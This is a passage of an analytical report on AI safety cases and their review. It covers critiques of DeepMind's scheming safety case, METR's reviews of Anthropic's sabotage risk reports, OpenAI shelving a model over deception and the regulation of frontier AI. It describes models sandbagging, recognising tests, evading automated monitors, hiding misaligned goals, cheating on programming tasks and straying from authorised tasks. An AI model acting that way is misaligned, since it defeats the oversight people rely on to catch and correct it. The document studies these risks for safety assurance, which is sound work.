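DeepMind called these doubts important but still expected its safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed DeepMind had accepted them as residual risks, but found no estimate of their size and no explanation of why they were acceptable. The objection is accurate on this point, although DeepMind wrote "almost certainly incapable" in the paper's abstract, which leaves some room for error. In the diagram of the argument, it wrote only that the model "could not" cause severe harm.

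### Twenty defeaters

Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The team had experience in safety assurance and AI evaluation, though some members had not worked on safety cases before. Following Leveson's remedy, they tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy.

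Two reviewers examined the logic of every claim, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They listed twenty defeaters and marked ten as already noted by DeepMind. One of those ten is a repeat, because the doubt about sandbagging and poor testing appears once for stealth and once for awareness. The table lists five of the twenty.

| Defeater | Who raised it | The reviewers' suggested answer |
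|---|---|---|
| AI agents have more chances to do harm than people, so they need less stealth. | DeepMind | Lower the stealth threshold, or strengthen the claim about oversight. |
| Commercial pressure may lead the developer to weaken oversight. | DeepMind | Limit the case to a setting with specified oversight, and do not apply it anywhere else. |
| The stealth tests may not resemble sabotage of code or research. | DeepMind | Run a wider range of tests, or argue that failing these is informative. |
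| A user may give a model the information that it would otherwise need situational awareness to find. | Reviewers | Show that the model lacks both abilities. |
| The tests examine the model mostly by itself, but the software and tools around it could help it avoid notice. | Reviewers | Test the whole system, or narrow the claim. |

Several of these answers require only a narrower claim, and the only drawback is that it is less reassuring than the broader one. The reviewers' list suggests no specific remedy for sandbagging, which is one of the most damaging doubts.

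Showing that the model lacks both abilities would be harder than showing that it lacks at least one. If DeepMind were 90% confident that the model lacked stealth and 90% confident that it lacked awareness, and these judgements were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. DeepMind could then be 99% confident that the model lacked at least one ability, but only 81% confident that it lacked both.

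The 99% is also too high because the judgements are not independent. A model that recognised the tests and deliberately failed them would invalidate both sets of results. Doing this would take some awareness and stealth, so the tests are least reliable for models with those abilities, which are the most important ones to detect.

DeepMind could dispute the reviewers' view that either ability might be enough by itself. One of the reviewers' examples is a model that is aware but not stealthy and manipulates employees into reducing oversight. DeepMind might say that doing this unnoticed is a form of stealth. DeepMind did not define its terms precisely enough to settle the matter.

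The reviewers also found evidence placed directly under a claim that needs an argument, the same fault that Feakins and colleagues had found in the cyber template. DeepMind claimed that its tasks "reflect stealth ability required in real-world scheming" and attached the tests as evidence. A description of a test can show what the model had to do, but it doesn't explain why a model that fails the test could not deceive people at work.

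### Harm that needs no stealth

The reviewers then analysed for themselves how an internally deployed model could contribute to severe harm. They sorted the routes into two broad classes. In precursor pathways, a model weakens safety measures in ways that a later model could exploit, or people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop understanding the systems they oversee. In harm-materialisation pathways, the harm comes directly from a misaligned model's actions or from an unsafe situation that employees create by mistake.

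The reviewers judged stealth and situational awareness helpful but unnecessary for routes to harm that begin with an employee's mistake. Such harm could happen even if DeepMind had tested both abilities perfectly. This seriously weakens a claim that the model could not cause severe harm at all, but weakens a claim about scheming much less. The reviewers identified these routes and rated their plausibility through group discussion and their own analysis, so the ratings are informed judgements.

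They also had to work out which system the claim was about. Their model of a deployed AI system has eleven components, including memory, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's evaluations mainly tested one, the language model. Some of the others, such as a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, might make the system safer. Memory might make it more dangerous by letting it build up knowledge over many sessions.

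DeepMind described the setting as "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An assessor would want stronger evidence for the larger deployment, where more could go wrong and the model might work on software that billions of people use.

### How much the tests support the claim

To weigh the evaluations, the reviewers used an idea from confirmation theory, the study of how far evidence supports a claim. They asked whether DeepMind's results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false:

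support = P(results if the claim is true) / P(results if the claim is false)

A ratio of one means that the results are not evidence either way. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time, while a model that could use such awareness on tasks like these would fail 20% of the time. The ratio is 4.75, which would raise someone's confidence that the model lacks situational awareness from 50% to about 83%. But a model might have awareness that these tasks do not bring out, and fail 60% of the time. The ratio would then be about 1.6, and confidence would rise from 50% to only about 61%.

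These figures are invented. The reviewers published only verbal ratings because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They found "moderate" support for the claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and did not reliably show the awareness that DeepMind's tests measured. They found only "weak" support for the claims that the model lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment.

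The reviewers counted the eleven situational-awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. A model that understood its situation could still fail the tests by giving up too soon or using its tools badly.

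The reviewers gave the most weight to two stealth tests. In one, the model had to do something subversive and hide the traces. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. Failing either is fairly good evidence of poor stealth. Failing a third test, which required long-term strategic rule-breaking, might only show that the model planned badly.

The reviewers were less consistent about the remaining two tests. One measured whether a model could sway people's decisions, and current models did so undetected 35–56% of the time. When weighing the evidence, the reviewers said both tests revealed little about stealth in particular, but in a later argument against DeepMind they treated them as weak evidence that its claim was false.

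The two reviewers found this work useful because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they said the resulting ratings were "not directly useful". The ratings are therefore best read as the opinions of people who were looking for faults. Their count of the awareness tests is more reliable because DeepMind released the evaluations, so others can check it.

### Does an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

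The reviewers challenged a claim in DeepMind's diagram that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper beyond the short comparison with employees. They also offered two historical counter-examples.

Two software failures caused large losses even though nobody involved was trying to do harm or hide anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

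DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital does not qualify because its loss was less than half the financial threshold. CrowdStrike exceeds that threshold, so it is a case of people under ordinary oversight causing severe harm, which refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it.

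However, DeepMind needed the claim only to show that a model *trying* to do harm would need exceptional stealth. The accident is relevant to that too, because someone checking an update sees the code but not the author's motive. If a dangerous update can get through when its author made an honest mistake, the same update could get through if the fault were deliberate.

But a saboteur has to identify in advance a dangerous update that will pass a company's checks. Suppose those checks stop 99 of every 100 dangerous changes. Over the years, a few honest mistakes will get through, and nobody will suspect the engineers whose mistakes were caught. A saboteur submitting dangerous changes at random would be caught 99 times on average before one succeeded. To do better, the saboteur must either know the checks well enough to predict which changes will pass or be stealthy enough to make repeated failures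 look innocent. CrowdStrike's accident shows that dangerous changes can pass, but not how much stealth someone needs to get one through deliberately.

An AI agent might find this easier than a person would. It can submit far more changes, and colleagues may dismiss its failed attempts as ordinary bugs. DeepMind had already listed the greater number of opportunities as a defeater.

A closer historical example is Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only briefly. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 on unauthorised positions that a trader had concealed. This refutes DeepMind's claim only if the trader lacked "top human-level" stealth. Without a definition of that term, anyone could defend the claim by saying that any successful saboteur must have been exceptionally stealthy, and no example could count against it.

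The problem goes beyond loose wording. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the top claim broad on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim would then cover an honest mistake by an AI agent, and the CrowdStrike outage is a direct counter-example to the assumption.

The accident therefore disproves the broad claim, but the claim about covert sabotage remains an unproven assumption. DeepMind could test that assumption by asking staff to plant harmless faults in the code they submit and counting how many its code reviewers catch. If the reviewers caught 98 out of 100, the company could assess the remaining risk and perhaps accept it. If they caught half, it would have to lower the level of stealth it considers dangerous.

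### The counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases to show that DeepMind had not justified its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm. They did not try to show that the model would cause such harm.

The counter-case on evaluations contains six criticisms. Some concern sandbagging and the narrowness of the tests. Another is that behaviour cannot show whether a model lacked awareness or had it and did not act on it, and another is that DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests alone were enough for a claim this serious. The reviewers think any one of the six, if strong enough, would be sufficient to undermine the case.

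One of the six objections is that black-box testing, in which testers see only a system's inputs and outputs, cannot demonstrate failure probabilities around 10⁻⁹. This objection would still apply if DeepMind fixed all the other problems. The limit is real, but the reviewers do not say whether the figure is per hour, per task or per deployment, or show that it is the right target for an AI model inside a company. The objection is a good reason to want other kinds of evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings, but a weaker reason to reject these tests.

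The counter-case on human oversight is more specific. DeepMind had not said who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. The reviewers add that people get tired of alerts, trust automated advice too readily and cannot read everything a fast model produces. Many copies of a model may also make the same mistake at once, which is much less likely with a group of employees. Most of this is general knowledge about people and machines, so it shows that DeepMind needed evidence about its own oversight, but not how well that oversight worked.

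The last counter-case is that test scores cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation. For instance, the company might update the model after testing it, or the model might be able to tamper with the code that evaluates it. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release when there is commercial pressure to go ahead. DeepMind had said that economic pressure might weaken oversight, but its safety case included no commitment that would prevent this.

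The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the three counter-cases but left them out to save space. Readers can examine DeepMind's argument claim by claim, but these two counter-cases appear mostly in prose.

### What the review shows about the method

The reviewers concluded that even a limited review using Assurance 2.0 could find important problems. Their review did find some, but the method may be only part of the reason. After a week learning about safety cases, each reviewer had first read the paper alone, without a structured procedure. Their combined notes already contained many of the concerns that they developed in the later analysis.

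The notes included some points that the later work did not develop. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might manage it some of the time. Nobody ran a parallel review with a different method, so it is hard to say how much the extra months added. The structured work did produce a more precise list, with each doubt linked to the claim it could undermine.

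If the developer had been in regular contact with the reviewers, it could have received the most important criticisms early. The reviewers say they could then have rejected the safety case quickly and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks. Instead, they spent much of their time putting those descriptions together themselves. They recommend several rounds of exchange, in which the developer answers each challenge and supplies more information, but this review covered only the first round.

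### Research or a release decision?

The strongest defence of DeepMind is that it may have published the case as research, where a list of unresolved doubts is normal and welcome. The reviewers say they judged it by the standard for a safety case that supports a deployment decision.

The evidence is mixed. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case and states that an experimental version of the model had not reached an alert threshold, which suggests that the case played some part in the company's risk assessment. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its approach to misalignment "exploratory" and says that its misalignment capability levels are only illustrative and have no explicit criteria for accepting risk. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* still described the approach as exploratory.

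If the case was only research, DeepMind did nothing wrong by leaving defeaters open, though people should not cite it as proof that the model was safe from scheming. If the company relied on the case for a release, someone should have resolved them or explicitly accepted the risks. Readers would have known which standard to apply if the paper had stated its purpose.

The reviewers praised DeepMind's clear structure and thoughtful evaluations, and called its decision to release them "commendable". They said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They also worried that their criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases.

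### Reusing the argument at a robotics firm

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues tried adapting DeepMind's case for RobotCorp, their fictional robotics firm with an AI coding agent. RobotCorp could not reuse DeepMind's claim about human oversight unchanged, because its own engineers, who had different skills and procedures, would be checking the code. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the claim, revised the defeaters about oversight and developed a new argument for this part of the case.

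They also considered whether the firm could withdraw the agent in time if something went wrong, and raised three challenges. There might be a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it. The model's capabilities might grow during the period the claim covers. And its code might already be in products customers have bought, where shutting down the agent would not remove it. To answer the last challenge, a firm would need some way to recall or update its robots.

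This is closer to what Assurance 2.0 requires, because the doubts changed the argument. Barrett and colleagues report that their analysis also changed the system's design and the decision itself. However, the example is fictional, so no company had to delay a product because a defeater was hard to resolve, and one of its authors helped invent the method.

The follow-up mainly aimed to check whether the person approving a system understands it. Barrett and colleagues worry that people now work under pressure to move faster, and that AI tools can write a coherent safety case that nobody has properly thought through. They propose that decision-makers write a statement defending their understanding, with evidence that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the safety argument. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

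Such a statement would make it harder for someone to accept a residual doubt by signing a document they have barely read. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for it but did not try them on decision-makers, so nobody yet knows whether the tests can tell real understanding from a well-prepared answer.

### What Google argues about Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers several of the subjects on which the reviewers had criticised the 2025 case, and is broader than that case, which rested on the model lacking two abilities. To assess the risk of losing control of the model, the report compares the model with set capability levels, makes a "holistic" assessment of the overall risk, and examines the model's alignment, including whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions. It also covers monitoring and prevention as a form of AI control.

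The holistic assessment has a section on key assumptions. These can serve the same purpose as defeaters if Google says which conclusion would fail without each assumption and what it would do if one proved false. The report's chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also discusses whether the model recognises evaluations or deliberately underperforms. DeepMind had named both possibilities as defeaters in 2025.

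Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It says that parts of the work are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. The reviewers are concerned that people might gradually lose the understanding they need for oversight. Human involvement is necessary to prevent that, but it is not enough, because a person who approves a hundred changes an hour understands little about any of them.

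## Whether any AI safety case has faced binding review

The team that found twenty defeaters in Google DeepMind's safety case could publish them, but nobody could make the company respond. British nuclear and offshore operators write for a regulator that can stop them. Binding review means examination by a body with legal power to refuse or stop operation if the safety case does not convince it. It has five parts:

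- The operator has a legal duty to submit the case.
- The reviewer can get the evidence behind it.
- The reviewer knows the technology well enough to judge.
- The reviewer can refuse, and the refusal has legal force.
- The reviewer looks again when the system changes.

Some of these parts now exist for frontier AI in some places, but no American or European developer has yet had to get a public body to accept its safety case before releasing a model.

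### Reactors, oil platforms and aircraft

The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to every British nuclear licence, and one of them requires a safety case. Offshore, the Safety Case Regulations of 2015 bar an operator from starting production on a platform until the regulators accept its safety case, which it must normally submit six months ahead. The operator therefore has a strong reason to supply whatever evidence the regulators ask for.

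Inspectors in the nuclear and offshore industries can also enter a site, demand documents and question staff, so they do not rely on the safety case alone. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) employs specialists in subjects such as structural integrity and human factors, and publishes the principles they use to assess safety cases. Offshore operators must also have independent experts verify the equipment that prevents major accidents.

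EDF, which operated the Hunterston B nuclear plant in Scotland, shut down a reactor there for inspection in March 2018 and found more cracks in the graphite core than the safety case allowed. It spent more than two years gathering evidence and revising the case. In August 2020 the regulator, ONR, permitted about six months of operation, after which EDF had to seek permission again. Because the old case had already set a limit on cracking, EDF and ONR could both see when it stopped applying.

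Inspectors can be wrong. In 2013 HSE inspectors judged that corrosion had made the stairways to the helideck on Chevron's Captain platform unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron had the metal tested, and nearly all of it met the British standard. A tribunal cancelled the notice, and in 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed that the tribunal could take the later tests into account. But a prohibition notice normally stays in force while the company appeals, so workers do not have to use a suspect staircase in the meantime.

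Aircraft certification relies more on set rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes detailed requirements, and a manufacturer is entitled to a certificate if its design meets them and the FAA finds no unsafe feature. Officials spend more time checking compliance than judging whether an overall argument is convincing. When a design has a novel feature the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. One general rule comes close to requiring a safety case, because manufacturers must analyse their systems and show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable.

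Legal power is of little use to a regulator that lacks information. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but the people who might have objected had not seen a reason to. Boeing had made part of the flight-control software more powerful during development, and the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash.

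Regulators also re-examine systems they have already approved. British nuclear operators carry out a major safety review about every ten years, and their licences require stricter control of modifications where a mistake could do more harm. Offshore operators must review their safety cases thoroughly at least every five years and need fresh acceptance for material changes. These intervals suit machinery that lasts for decades, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year, so most of an AI regulator's work would be re-examination.

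### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments repeatedly since 2025, which is the closest frontier AI has come to regular outside scrutiny. Anthropic calls the documents risk reports, not safety cases, but they have much the same structure. In the first, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting a hidden flaw in code or corrupting the next model's training data. It based its conclusion on three general claims about the models and an analysis of nine routes to harm.

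The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a core argument in eight numbered claims, including that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, and then lists the argument's limitations. This is in substance a safety case. Its weak point is the one Khlaaf and Myers West criticize, since a reviewer cannot show that a risk exceeds "very low" unless the term is defined.

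METR began its first review on 20 August 2025, when both models were already in public use. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw the unredacted report, sample data from alignment tests and a draft review by another team at Anthropic. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR wanted to compare the answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent.

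One item on the checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which makes the monitoring less informative. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reader of the published document could not have found this error, because doing so required the company's internal records.

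Over the whole process, METR cut its list of significant issues from six to three and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine. It still thought that a model might act on misaligned goals almost by instinct, without writing anything about them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the models had not recognised its tests. But it agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models were not very capable.

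The disagreements were larger over Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, the first major objection was again that the model might recognise when it was being tested. METR also saw misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs.

METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

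The survey would be weak evidence even without that problem. If the 16 employees were a random sample, a result of zero would still be compatible with about 17% of the staff thinking otherwise, and in the original answers the share was 31%. The survey also measures employees' beliefs about the model rather than its capabilities.

METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points, and some of the private answers made METR more doubtful. Anthropic disclosed that its tests of whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in other experiments.

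After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones but kept both major objections. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. At 10%, if the company picks sessions at random, a single bad action has a 90% chance of going unmonitored.

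METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came after the decision to release it, so Anthropic obtained part of the support for its safety argument by taking the risk that the argument was about.

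### More access, and more redactions

METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered the danger that models might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) called the report's evidence "inadequate" to establish its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion with only the report to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests.

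Anthropic planned to amend the report. METR considered the expected changes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and still did not find the conclusion adequately supported. ONR would not let a reactor start on a safety case with that defect. Opus 4.6 was already on the market, and METR had no power to remove it.

Some of METR's work came before release, but it was brief. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from the available evidence that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the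 final text.

The terms improved that autumn. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still had only the report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication of their review, though it redacted nothing. In the same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said that evaluators should hold no equity in the firms they evaluate.

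The results appeared on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers.

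The wider access mattered because the private version of the August report was less reassuring than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its best estimate was just under two, and it considered an overall speedup of more than two plausible.

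Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. No outsider has the authority to decide whether Anthropic has met it and whether the company's own safety rule therefore applies.

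Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the Trust had not done so and argues that it should next time.

### What the law allows

Legislators have mostly required AI developers to write and publish documents and to report accidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the newest American laws. The table shows the position in December 2026.

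| Law | What large developers must do | Can anyone reject the safety argument and stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the code also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. | Not in advance. The European Commission can later have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, summarise risk assessments for new frontier models, and report critical incidents within 15 days. | No. The state can seek fines. |
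| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. | No. The state can seek fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation. |
| Illinois's SB 315, in effect from the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, among other duties. | No. Developers need an audit, not an auditor's permission to release. |

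The European model report is the closest thing to a safety case in these laws. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, state its safety margins and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to companies that do not sign.

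The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. It acts through the AI Office, which can demand documents, test a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. If a developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore has most of what binding review requires, but a developer only has to send its report by the time the model goes on the market and can release the model without waiting for a response.

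That delay matters more when the developer has published the model's weights, because users keep their copies whatever the Commission orders. A developer can withdraw a model within hours if people can use it only through the developer's servers, but even that is too late for the fast-moving cyberattack that Goemans and colleagues left unanswered in their template.

The American state laws make it easier to punish dishonesty than to reject a bad argument. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that honestly publishes a weak argument has not broken that rule. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so California looks at more than releases.

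The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Even with the ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have challenged that judgement only afterwards.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the bill weaker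 than the main one already before Congress.

HSE inspectors stopped the use of Chevron's stairways first, and the company then had to prove its case to a tribunal. Under the court requirement in Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove its case before it could stop a release. Suppose the evidence leaves a 5% chance that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and nobody can reduce that uncertainty. A nuclear-style regulator would refuse the release because the developer has not shown that the model is safe enough, but a judge applying the bill would probably allow it because the government has not shown that a catastrophe is imminent.

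Some governments and legislators prefer controls other than safety cases. China has required security assessments and registration for many public generative AI services since August 2023, and in practice companies wait for approval. The assessment mostly concerns prohibited content, and one test requires at least 90% of a sample of answers to be acceptable. The review is binding, but it resembles aircraft certification more than a safety case because the developer does not have to argue that its model could not cause a catastrophe. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright.

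### OpenAI's refusal of its own model

Developers sometimes decide not to release their own models. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

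OpenAI gave up a planned release in a competitive market because of what its staff found, which is good evidence that internal safety tests are not always a formality. At well-run nuclear plants, the operator also makes most of the decisions not to go ahead, as EDF did when it shut the reactor for inspection.

But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. It could have lowered the standard or released the model anyway without breaking a licence. Outsiders also learned about a model that failed, from which they can infer little about how narrowly others have passed. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and no outside body had to agree that it met the standard GPT-6.1 had missed. EDF needed outside approval to restart its reactor, although it could shut it down without asking anyone.

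### The case for keeping review voluntary

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the best argument for not starting with a regulator. Cotra says the science of measuring whether people might lose control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" a safety case. Companies make claims that are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for testing whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on alignment benchmarks because it learned in training to game them.

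She concludes that outside investigators should first behave like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risks, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and developers could copy safety methods that work. A regulator that had to accept or reject safety cases today might make a poor method a legal requirement. Its approval could also give people the same false sense of security that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod programme.

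Voluntary review has also given outsiders an unusual amount of access. In 2025 METR had one interview with an employee, and a year later it had access similar to an employee's. No new law required this. A company might share less with an organisation that could use the material to stop a release, and the company's lawyers would probably want to approve each answer.

A government could hire enough people to review safety cases, although supporters of voluntary review also point out that few have the necessary skills. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months. If developers released 20 important models a year and each review took ten times as much work, the reviews would occupy about 67 people. The government would have to compete with AI companies for them, and they would still lack the settled methods that Cotra says are missing.

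### The case against it

A company that volunteers for review also chooses its terms. Anthropic decided when METR would see its reports, how much access it would have and which findings the public could read. To its credit, Anthropic has so far allowed serious criticism to appear. A developer with more to hide could choose a friendlier reviewer or none at all, and the public could not compel it to do otherwise.

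The industry's main joint commitment, an accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, has the same weakness. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg said companies would review risks internally and bring in outside auditors, whose reports their boards would then examine independently (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The final review therefore falls to a board whose company may lose money if it delays the product.

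Cotra hopes that outsiders can read the evidence and form their own views, but in November redactions hid most of what had persuaded METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should obtain the full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A regulator would not need a subpoena, because its inspectors can read trade secrets without publishing them. ONR and HSE already handle confidential material this way.

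The immaturity of the methods is at least as good a reason for caution as for delaying regulation. If nobody can yet verify that a model is safe, neither can its developer. In the meantime, a nuclear-style licence would keep the model off the market, while under voluntary review the developer may release it. Cotra objects to treating today's claims as ready for an audit, but she expects that the industry will need shared technical standards with uniform enforcement, and she does not argue that developers should be free to release such models indefinitely.

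Governments could introduce the parts of binding review at different times. They could require developers to submit a safety argument and open the underlying records to public inspectors before there is a settled method for judging the argument, and doing so would help to develop one. The EU has begun to do this. Governments could also let inspectors suspend a release while they investigate a specific concern, without requiring full certification, just as HSE inspectors closed a staircase without a complete theory of offshore safety.

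The objection still holds, but more narrowly than when the first AI safety cases appeared in 2024. Developers now have legal duties to explain their safety work, outsiders have examined internal evidence in detail, and the European Commission can have a model withdrawn. But in Europe and the United States, a developer can still release a frontier model before any public body has accepted the argument that the model is safe. Wilkinson's remedy for confirmation bias, a regulator strong enough to challenge a safety case and reject it, has not been tried on frontier AI.

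## Whether established safety practice is the right standard for AI

In most of their objections, the engineers judge AI safety cases against nuclear, offshore and aviation practice. This standard is fair only if the older practice works and also suits something like a language model. Safety engineers admit there is little evidence on whether it works, and some AI safety researchers deny that it suits language models.

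### How well safety cases work in older industries

Habli and colleagues work on safety cases themselves, but they found very little research on whether the method works as a whole. Researchers had published a great deal on notations, software tools and ways to calculate confidence, but had done much less to find out whether any of it made systems safer. Habli and colleagues warned that the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy". They thought researchers should ask whether a safety case does more good than the alternatives, rather than whether safety cases work, because writing one leaves engineers less time and money for other safety work.

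HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) was an early British attempt to measure the effect of safety cases offshore. It compared the risk on 13 installations before and after the improvements planned in their safety cases. The operators' figures implied about four deaths a year across all 13 before the work and about 1.2 afterwards, a fall of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, and one small installation showed no improvement. HSE warned that commercial changes and other new rules had probably contributed to the reduction.

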